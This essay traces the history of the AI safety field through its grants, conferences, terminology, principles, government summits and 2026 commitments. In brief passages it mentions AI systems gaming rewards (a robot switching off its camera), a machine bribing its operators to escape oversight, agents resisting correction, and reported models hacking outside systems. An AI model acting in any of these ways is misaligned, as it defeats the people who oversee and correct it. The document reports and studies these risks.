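By far the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy, which his institute ran jointly with the Cambridge centre. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), this would make his institute the largest in the world working on responses to smarter-than-human machines. By January 2017 he was directing the new centre, according to the Future of Life Institute (2017). Russell received the next largest grant, about $343,000. Two researchers at MIRI, the organisation that had done the most to spread the concern, shared just under $300,000,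 or 4.5 per cent of the total.

People who had attended the San Juan conference led 14 of the 37 funded projects and received about $3.57 million, or 53 per cent of the money. Without Bostrom's centre, their share falls to 40 per cent. The organisers had invited many of the people most likely to apply, so these figures don't prove favouritism. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the final selection meeting, thought that the reviewers had judged proposals on their quality and favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety.

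Five members of the 2009 panel also won grants: Dietterich, Parkes, Selman, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. Dietterich planned to study "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers had not foreseen. An ordinary AI planner uses its model of the world to choose the action with the best expected result, which is dangerous when the model leaves something out. Dietterich wanted a system that would detect unexpected changes, rule out unsafe actions before looking for the best one, and ask a person for help when necessary.

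Several grants paid for work on how machines could learn what people want. Owain Evans, who had been a student at MIT when he attended the conference, pointed out that existing methods inferred people's preferences from their choices by assuming they chose perfectly. Such a program would conclude that someone who keeps failing to give up smoking wants to smoke. Evans planned to include procrastination, addiction and limited foresight in his model of how people choose, and to test the results against people's own judgements of what they preferred. Christiano received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if involved.

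MIRI's larger grant funded more theoretical work, including simple models of agents that would not resist correction by their programmers. Veloso worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, Heather Roff on human control of weapons, and Michael Webb on the economic effects of AI.

Many of the grants were small, including twelve for less than $100,000. Katja Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her $49,310 grant would pay for a part-time researcher for about a year.

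### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* reviewed the projects after a year and a half. By the Future of Life Institute's count, they had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the researchers had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. A little over one paper per grant is a reasonable result for small projects, most of which were only halfway through. One of the workshops, which Steinhardt organised at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016, seemed to Open Philanthropy to have helped the field grow.

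The foundation had mixed opinions of the individual projects. Dewey, who had joined its staff, thought four of them were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising enough that the foundation might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism, the movement that tries to find ways of doing the most good, and these recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. The foundation had also become more worried that some academics were relabelling their existing research as safety work without changing it.

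The reviewers had reasons to be generous. Dewey had helped draft the priorities document and run the grants competition, and Future of Life Institute staff read the review before it was published. The criticisms are therefore more believable than the praise.

The research also had an important gap. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks, although deep learning had produced the progress in perception that Selman described. Open Philanthropy thought the application process might be partly to blame. The organisers had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would have expected one graduate student to cost.

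An official at America's National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that publicity about the grants had also influenced a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no direct evidence.

### Candour behind closed doors

AI researchers had good reason to want privacy after the alarming headline about the 2009 panel. A researcher who speculated about superintelligence in front of journalists in 2015 could expect similar coverage. Hassabis and George also ran or worked for rival efforts to build human-level AI, and would have had to be careful about saying publicly when they expected it to arrive. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute had once argued against publishing its board minutes for a related reason, that people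 find it harder to be frank when they have a varied outside audience in mind.

Some critics attended, including Hanson and Bill Hibbard, but both already took superintelligence seriously. Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book about whether a single AI could suddenly improve itself and leave the rest of the world behind. Hibbard had attacked the Singularity Institute's plans for a friendly superintelligence in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), partly because he thought they neglected politics. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, two members of the 2009 panel who became prominent sceptics about the danger, are on neither list of participants, though they may have been invited.

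The conference left out other people too. The booklet lists no serving government officials and nobody from an institution in Asia. The 2009 panel had discussed privacy, but the 2015 programme does not mention it. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge centre and attended the conference, called it "private" and wrote that the public needed a voice in such discussions.

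The rule on quotation also kept outsiders from learning what the participants had disagreed about or how many of them thought an intelligence explosion was likely. Outsiders could read only a letter on which thousands of people agreed, so the agreement may have looked broader than it was.

It was reasonable to meet in private to get these people to talk to each other for the first time. Privacy is harder to defend when deciding which research to fund, and the grants programme was based on priorities that came directly from the conference. The open competition partly made up for this, since 23 of the 37 winning projects had leaders who had not been in San Juan.

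## How did the field's vocabulary change along the way?

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky and the other extropians mostly talked about the singularity. By 2001 he was writing about "Friendly AI", and the 2015 letter called for research on a similar goal, "robust and beneficial" AI. Most of the newer terms suited people who would have been embarrassed to use the older ones, because the newer terms sounded more sober and usually committed their users to fewer claims.

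### Singularity, seed AI and Friendly AI

Burden and colleagues recount that in the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann used "singularity" for a point at which technological progress would become incomprehensibly fast. Vinge popularised the word, first among science-fiction readers and then at the NASA symposium. His version was mainly a claim about the limits of prediction, and it was looser than Good's intelligence explosion because it did not require a machine that designs better machines.

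Ray Kurzweil then used "singularity" to describe a rate of progress. He expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of technological progress, and he dated the singularity to 2045. In 2007 Yudkowsky divided believers into three schools, which used the word to mean accelerating change, a limit to prediction or an intelligence explosion. Because the schools shared a word, a critic who found fault with Kurzweil's graphs could easily think he had also refuted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

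Yudkowsky's terms were more exact. By 2000 he was using "seed AI" for the cause he had in mind, a program that rewrites itself. He called the aim "Friendly AI" and wrote about it for people who might build such a program. In his 2001 design, the AI's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would revise its idea of friendliness as it learned.

Yudkowsky had to give up part of Vinge's idea. If nobody can foresee anything about a superintelligence, nobody can design one that will stay benevolent, so he had to assume that people could know at least one thing about it in advance.

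In 2004 he proposed that such a machine should pursue "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become better versions of themselves, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues point out that he did not settle how much agreement would be enough. Few AI researchers would have known how to use the phrase in their work.

### Bostrom's broader terms

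Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He published it in a journal founded by transhumanists, but wrote it like a policy analyst. His definition covered permanent damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction, and his list of risks included nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. A badly programmed superintelligence was one entry among many. In Bostrom's example, someone tells it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

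An expert on pandemics could use this term without having any opinion about AI. But unlike "Friendly AI", it didn't indicate what anyone should build or avoid building.

The mathematician Jack Schwartz, a critic of AI, wrote about "artificial superintelligences" in 1987. Bostrom took up the word "superintelligence" in the late 1990s and deliberately left open how anybody might create such an intellect. The term doesn't specify when or how quickly one would arrive, or whether people could predict its behaviour, so a philosopher could ask what would follow if one existed without first defending a forecast. Bostrom's early readers were mostly futurists and philosophers, but his 2014 book reached a general audience, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it.

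The titles of the main meetings show roughly when the word "singularity" declined. It appeared in the title of the Foresight Institute's spring gathering in 2000 and in those of all seven Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012. None of the six largest meetings since then, from San Juan in 2015 to New Delhi in 2026, had it in the title. This was partly because the Singularity Institute had sold the name along with the Summit.

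### Friendly AI in 2001 and the open letter of 2015

The 2015 letter was written for AI researchers. Engineers call a system "robust" if it keeps working when conditions change, and few people would object to "beneficial". The table compares phrases from the letter with Yudkowsky's description of what he considered the default scenario for advanced AI.

| Subject | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Open letter (2015) | What became of the claim |
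|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | "the first self-modifying transhuman AI" | "increasingly capable AI systems" | Growing ability survived. The single machine that rewrites itself did not. |
| Its power | "nearly absolute physical power over our world" | an "impact on society" that is "likely to increase" | It survived in a much weaker form. |
| The speed | the "maximum potential speed" of self-improvement | AI research is "progressing steadily" | It disappeared. |
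| Who decides | how far "a Friendly AI would choose" to use its power | "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" | The machine's aims still matter, but people now set them. |

The change in the last row is the largest. Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could overrule the machine, so everything depended on its character. The letter reads as though people would stay in charge and needed better methods for getting what they wanted. It does not define "we", though a company, its customers and its government may want different things from the same system.

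Two of Yudkowsky's beliefs survived fairly well: that ability alone does not make a machine good for people, and that research on the problem should start early. His more alarming claims had not vanished either. In the research priorities attached to the letter, the drafters quoted Eric Horvitz's questions about a dangerous superintelligence and an "intelligence explosion".

### Alignment leaves the choice of values open

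Two months before the San Juan conference, Stuart Russell wrote in a discussion on the website Edge that his field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He was addressing other AI researchers, and he presented this as a change in the goal of AI itself rather than a separate specialty for people worried about AI. He called the task the value alignment problem and thought it would have to be solved even for fairly unintelligent machines if they worked among people. A month after his post, MIRI also used the verb "align" in the title of its research agenda.

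Many researchers soon dropped "value" and just said "alignment". Burden and colleagues count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, a machine that served a dictator's values would be aligned, though Yudkowsky would not have called it Friendly. This change made the problem easier to work on, because engineers can test whether a system does what its designers intend without first deciding what is good for everyone. Somebody still has to decide whose intentions should count.

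### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Roman Yampolskiy was already writing about "AI safety engineering" in 2011. The term reached many more machine-learning researchers in 2016 through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others. Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the San Juan conference. *Concrete Problems* focused on accidents, which it described as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster. The six thought people could discuss such failures productively without bringing in superintelligence. The discussion had moved from benevolence and humanity's wishes to problems that a graduate student could study in a simulation.

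People still define AI safety in at least two incompatible ways, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) show in *What Is AI Safety?*. On the broad definition, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, including biased decisions, invasions of privacy and lost livelihoods. On the narrow definition, the field is only or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause.

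The two definitions sometimes appear on the same page. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that Wikipedia's article on AI safety first covered accidents, misuse and "other harmful consequences", then emphasized existential risks in particular. They distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one they apply in practice. Many researchers would probably accept the broad definition if asked, yet they treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal or as part of another field.

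Some researchers define AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the practice of identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and reducing them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude much of the field's central work, such as arguments about whether intelligent agents in general have reason to seek power, and proposals to license the largest AI models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition, partly because the harms are connected. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because similar material was in the text it learned from. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Their definition still leaves out some work, such as research on whether a government may legitimately use AI to make certain decisions,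 because the answer might be no even if the system harmed nobody.

### What a broad term makes possible, and what it costs

Two researchers might each find a way to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, one because of worries about criminals this year and the other because the same method might help control a superintelligence. Since the term "AI safety" covers both, they can run nearly identical experiments, read each other's papers and apply to the same funder without having to agree on which concern matters. The grants programme that followed San Juan had worked the same way.

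The second researcher needs an extra premise, that lessons from present systems will carry over to future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this premise is separate from the experiment. If funders or conference organisers require researchers to accept it, they will tend to select people who already believe in the catastrophe, whatever the quality of their experiments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules about the harm its products do now.

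A broad term has drawbacks too. Researchers can use it to relabel work they were doing anyway, as Open Philanthropy suspected after the 2015 grants. It's also hard to tell what people have agreed to. A politician who supports "AI safety" may want to prevent human extinction or to stop chatbots from giving bad medical advice.

People mainly worried about catastrophe fear that a broad field would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophic risks would still get priority if work on them did the most to reduce harm, though they suspect other work would do more. But they compare the narrow field with an ideal broad one, where people rank every project by the harm it is likely to prevent. No definition of the field can make funders do that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to carry out and assess, so reviewers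 who like clear results would tend to favour it, even if research on a more distant danger were worth more. Their case against drawing an arbitrary line between harms is strong, but they have not shown that a broad field would divide its money well.

### The return of "Super Intelligence"

Governments were using "AI safety" by 2023, when Britain put the term in the title of its summit at Bletchley Park. But in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. In 2026 the American government adopted a word that futurists had used decades earlier.

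Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces President Donald Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" to July 2025, when Trump said of the technology, "it's not artificial, it's genius." Trump later tried out "supreme intelligence" and polled followers on social media, then announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later, on the day he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, he issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law allowed.

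The order does not use "super intelligence" in the futurists' sense. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes its definition, which points to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". It does not mention human ability, so an email spam filter would qualify. The law firm Wiley confirms in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changed the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. That could still change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

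Trump kept the futurists' excitement but mostly left out their fear. In the order, he praised systems that do "much more than imitate" parts of human intelligence. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, found it unclear whether Trump meant to refer to the existing concept of superintelligence. In the same United Nations speech, he ridiculed people who say that AI will kill everyone, though he also said "we have to be careful". In early December, he said the technology might sometimes be "too super".

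Officials applied the order unevenly. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended it to emails, speeches and job titles but preserved legal language and historical records. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed still had "AI" in their descriptions, by Giella's count. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Elon Musk, who had spoken in San Juan about an intelligence explosion, said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI.

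People outside the government kept using the older meaning, which made some serious proposals ambiguous. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He was asking for limits on the most powerful systems, but an official who followed the executive order literally would read the call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban all AI.

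## How did private meetings become standing institutions after 2015?

The Future of Life Institute held its next large conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, two years after San Juan. Biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering at the same conference centre in 1975, and a panel of AI researchers had met there in 2009. By the end of 2023, the British government had hosted a summit on AI safety and was turning a temporary team into a permanent office for testing AI systems.

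### Who came to Asilomar in 2017

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) contains the programme, a caption for the group photograph and a list of people who missed the photograph. The caption and list together have 157 entries, one of which is a question mark. Demis Hassabis and the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati were on the programme but are in neither, so about 160 people probably attended, twice as many as in San Juan.

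The list includes eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel, compared with five in 2015. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, the two prominent sceptics missing from San Juan, came this time, as did Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research. The organisers also brought in some of the other groups that had been missing. Jason Matheny, who ran a research agency for America's intelligence services, spoke on a policy panel with officials from the United Nations, Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. Bostrom, Drexler, Kurzweil, Omohundro and Yudkowsky also attended.

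*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by a blogger who attended, gives the best account of the atmosphere. One of the most popular talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his study of the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. If such cases were common, more researchers were interested than anybody realised, and a public meeting could quickly reveal this.

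The organisers again placed superintelligence in the middle of the programme, after economics and the prospects for human-level AI. The blogger thought this let nervous guests tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment. He called the conference a wildly successful effort to make the subject normal. He wrote that it convinced everyone present that everyone else valued research on AI's goals, and that this belief was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

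### How the participants adopted 23 principles

The conference is best known for a list of principles. Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers produced it:

1. They collected opinions from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a draft list.
2. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list heavily.
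3. At Asilomar, small groups debated the wording, added several principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers surveyed everybody on each version and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported.

A threshold that high favours statements that are hard to oppose, such as the principle that AI should benefit as many people as possible. The blogger called most of the drafts "generic platitudes" and enjoyed watching brilliant people argue about them. A Harvard professor led a calm discussion at his table, but his girlfriend heard that other tables had almost come to blows.

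Yet a few of the principles are surprisingly bold. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. One of the longer-term principles requires strict controls on any system that improves or copies itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion. Another reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Eight years earlier, a group of AI researchers had met at Asilomar and proposed telling the public that such developments were unlikely.

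The vote does not show that nine in ten participants shared Bostrom's worry. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, supported a principle against assuming any upper limit on what AI could do, because he disliked unjustified assumptions of every kind. But he told the organisers that the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists.

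Within weeks, Bill Hibbard objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (2017) that the principles required explanations only when an AI caused harm or helped to decide a court case. He wanted the public to know the purpose of every advanced system and how it worked.

Nobody had the job of enforcing the principles, so their later history is mostly one of endorsements. California politicians could support them twice because doing so committed them to nothing. The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) expressed support for the principles as "guiding values", and Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the state senate's vote was unanimous. The lower house later passed a second resolution with the same summary, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), by 74 votes to none. It then went to a senate committee,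 and no later action is recorded.

In 2023 the California Legislature put the number of signatories at 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The institute still showed the same total, 5,720, more than two years later.

### What the organisers borrowed from 1975

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus linked to cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist objected, and Berg stopped. Katja Grace tells the story in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study she wrote for MIRI partly to find out whether people worried about AI could learn from the episode.

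By 1973 biologists could combine DNA from any two organisms. Participants at a conference that summer voted to ask America's National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy gave the job to a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. As far as anyone knows, all of them complied, although nobody had yet shown that the experiments would cause harm.

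The meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 21 journalists, so the number of scientists was slightly lower than the usual figure of about 140. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. In the final session the participants debated each part and voted by show of hands. Nearly all agreed that most of the research could resume with adequate precautions.

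Those precautions were physical containment (better laboratory barriers and procedures) and biological containment (bacteria and carrier DNA designed to be safer). The scientists matched the level of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and put off the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. The agency relaxed them over the years as biologists learned more about the risks.

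The NIH's role is the biggest difference between the two meetings. A biologist who ignored the guidelines could lose a grant, but no comparable body paid for AI research at Google or Facebook. In Lampel and Meyer's terms, the 1975 conference had a strong mandate and the 2017 conference a weak one. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg pointed out that most of the scientists in 1975 worked for public institutions, while most AI scientists work for private companies.

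The two meetings also differed in who initiated them. The organisers in 1975 were among the leading molecular biologists, and three of them won Nobel prizes. Grace observed in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led efforts to address the risks of AI. Five of the seven members of the 2017 conference's scientific committee were AI researchers, but the institute behind it was still run mainly by people outside the field.

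### Did experts and industry set the terms?

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which has many admirers, kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Critics have long argued that this turned a political question into a technical one. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) applies the argument to AI. It accuses the Future of Life Institute of using the Asilomar name to win acceptance for longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. Blue and Hogan also argue that the public had no say in the agenda or the principles, and that the process strengthened the industry's control over how governments treat AI. They consider it worse than the 1975 meeting because many of the people involved stood to make money from the technology.

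Several of their facts are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number in the organisers' records. They may have confused participants with signatories, since the institute's page at one time put the number of researchers who had signed at 1,200. They name Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic of the AI industry, among the scholars who were "conspicuously absent", but she is in the photograph. They describe the sessions as being partly about how to get round regulation, but the programme listed the question of how to update laws and treaties "to keep pace with AI". They credit Nick Bostrom with the concept of effective altruism, which other Oxford philosophers developed.

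They also exaggerate how much the meeting focused on extinction. One of the five half-day sessions covered superintelligence and another covered human-level AI, while the rest dealt mainly with economics, law and ethics. Two of the principles concern privacy and one concerns courts.

The main criticism still holds after these corrections. The other five scholars Blue and Hogan list as absent, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, do not appear in the records. None of the 23 principles mentions discrimination by algorithms, which researchers had already documented. The participants included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor. The public could sign the finished principles but had no part in writing them.

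Sundaram (2023) gives the best reply in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*. She accepts much of the case against the 1975 meeting, and notes that only one bioethicist attended. But she argues that people govern a technology in many ways besides passing laws, and that AI researchers have already used more of them than the biologists did. They have written open letters, organised as workers inside their companies, set up centres that advise governments, and changed the rules of their own conferences. On this view, the 2017 meeting was one tool among several, and it is unfair to judge it as if it were meant to replace legislation.

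Sundaram successfully answers the charge that Asilomar crowded out other kinds of control, but her reply is weaker on the complaint about democracy because nearly all her examples involve people who work on AI. The institute's later conduct is a better answer to that complaint. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in asking for three American policies to deal with both present and future harms. By 2025 it was no longer relying on scientists and companies to regulate themselves, and it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was, among other conditions, "strong public buy-in".

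Historians of biology still disagree about whether such self-regulation works. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) studied the first NIH guidelines and concluded that self-regulation is feasible. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, grants that the approach may have protected scientists' independence in the short run but argues that it eventually made people distrust them.

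### How safety became ordinary AI research

Conferences could make interest in AI safety respectable, but doctoral students also needed problems to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on AI accidents by Dario Amodei and his co-authors, offered five. It illustrated them with a cleaning robot and sorted them by what the robot's designer had got wrong.

The designer may have given the robot the wrong goal. If the goal leaves out the furniture, the robot may break things in its way, a problem called side effects. If it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it may switch off its own camera. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted.

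Alternatively, the goal may be right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owner does not want to answer a question about every object on the floor. Amodei and his colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. It becomes harder as systems take on work that people cannot easily judge.

The last two problems arise from learning. A robot experimenting with new ways to mop should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). And a robot trained in an office should notice that a factory is different and become more careful, rather than confidently applying its old habits (distributional shift).

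A student could measure whether a new method helped with any of these problems, and people who feared superintelligence could recognise their concerns in most of the list. For example, Good's machine that bribes its operators is an extreme failure of oversight.

Researchers could present this work at workshops held at the main AI conferences. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, had organised one in 2016 with money from Musk's grants. By 2019 two of the largest general AI conferences had their own safety workshops. The following year NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every author to include a statement on the ethics and possible social consequences of their research. Sundaram considers the requirement an important step but acknowledges that it has difficulties. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist a year later.

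Meetings took up bolder subjects as AI improved. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) contains notes from a July 2025 workshop on what kind of society could remain stable after machines match people at everything. One talk was about whether good values could survive competition with less scrupulous ones. *Concrete Problems* had avoided this sort of question nine years earlier so that AI researchers would listen.

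Universities and companies meanwhile created permanent posts. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley opened in 2016. In Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gained a sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and CSER (2017) reported that both sent people to Asilomar. Companies were also hiring quickly. Viktoriya Krakovna and Paul Christiano had been students at the time of the San Juan meeting, but two years later the Asilomar programme listed Krakovna under DeepMind and Christiano under OpenAI, where Amodei and Catherine Olsson also worked.

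Teams inside companies can be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a group to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the group less than a year later. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

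### How large the field has become

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on what people count. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work, compared with about 400 in 2022. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 AI safety papers published between 2017 and 2022, or about 2 per cent of all AI papers.

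McAleese counted a few hundred people at organisations mainly concerned with advanced AI. They could not have written the 30,000 papers the Observatory counted over six years, so its total must include much work by researchers who would not say they belonged to the field. Neither count extends to 2026, so McAleese's is probably too low by now.

Individual organisations have grown as well. The Future of Life Institute, which relied almost entirely on volunteers in 2015, now has more than 35 full-time staff. The field is still small, at about 1,100 people, for a subject that presidents and prime ministers discuss.

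### Two letters in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance, and said that nobody was doing so.

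The companies did not pause. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues criticized the letter because they thought phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

In May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman signed it, as did the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hassabis, who had refused to sign the first letter, also signed. His change is easy to understand, because the statement, unlike the first letter, didn't ask the companies to give anything up. But it may have had more effect on outsiders, because the fear of extinction was harder to dismiss as a fringe belief once the heads of the leading AI companies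 had endorsed it.

The institute's own appeals became more demanding over the years, and more people signed them.

| Year | Appeal | What the signatories supported | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open letter | Research on robust and beneficial AI | About 8,600 in the first year |
| 2017 | Asilomar principles | Shared values for AI research and use | 5,720 |
| 2023 | Pause letter | A halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4 | 31,810 |
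| 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 106,385 |

These totals do not measure opinion among AI researchers, because anybody can sign such an appeal online. Their growth partly reflects how many more people had used a chatbot and read about the dangers in the news.

### Bletchley Park and the state institutes

The British government invited ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Like the San Juan and Asilomar meetings, the summit had a limited guest list and produced a short text that nearly everyone could accept. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

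After the meeting, the British government did something a nonprofit could not, turning a temporary team of experts into an AI Safety Institute with public money and the job of testing new models. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Christiano later became its head of AI safety. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, led by Bengio, who had spoken at Asilomar in 2017. His group published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second about a year later.

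At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their plans for dealing with severe risks. Each company would set its own limits in advance for what it considered intolerable risk, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks within those limits.

Later summit hosts were less interested in catastrophe. In Paris in February 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the final statement. The word "safety" disappeared from the titles of the Paris and New Delhi summits, and from the names of the British and American institutes. But both institutes, which had come out of the summits, kept their staff and went on testing models for safety.

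### The commitments of late 2026

On 14 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, President Donald Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". But fifteen days later, he met the heads of AI companies at the White House to sign an agreement on safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord is voluntary, as stated in the headline summary of *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety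 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

Blue and Hogan's criticism fits this accord much better than the 2017 conference. The companies that build the technology agreed to check themselves, with the government's approval and without a public debate. In 1976 the NIH could at least withhold money from a laboratory that broke the rules. The accord has no such penalty, although it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

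On the day of the signing, the press was also discussing a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Existential risk, a term Bostrom had introduced in a transhumanist journal, was now something a company might have to disclose before selling shares.

France tried to get more countries involved. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held talks with about fifty people, some in Paris and some online. They included heads of government, researchers and leaders of the main AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

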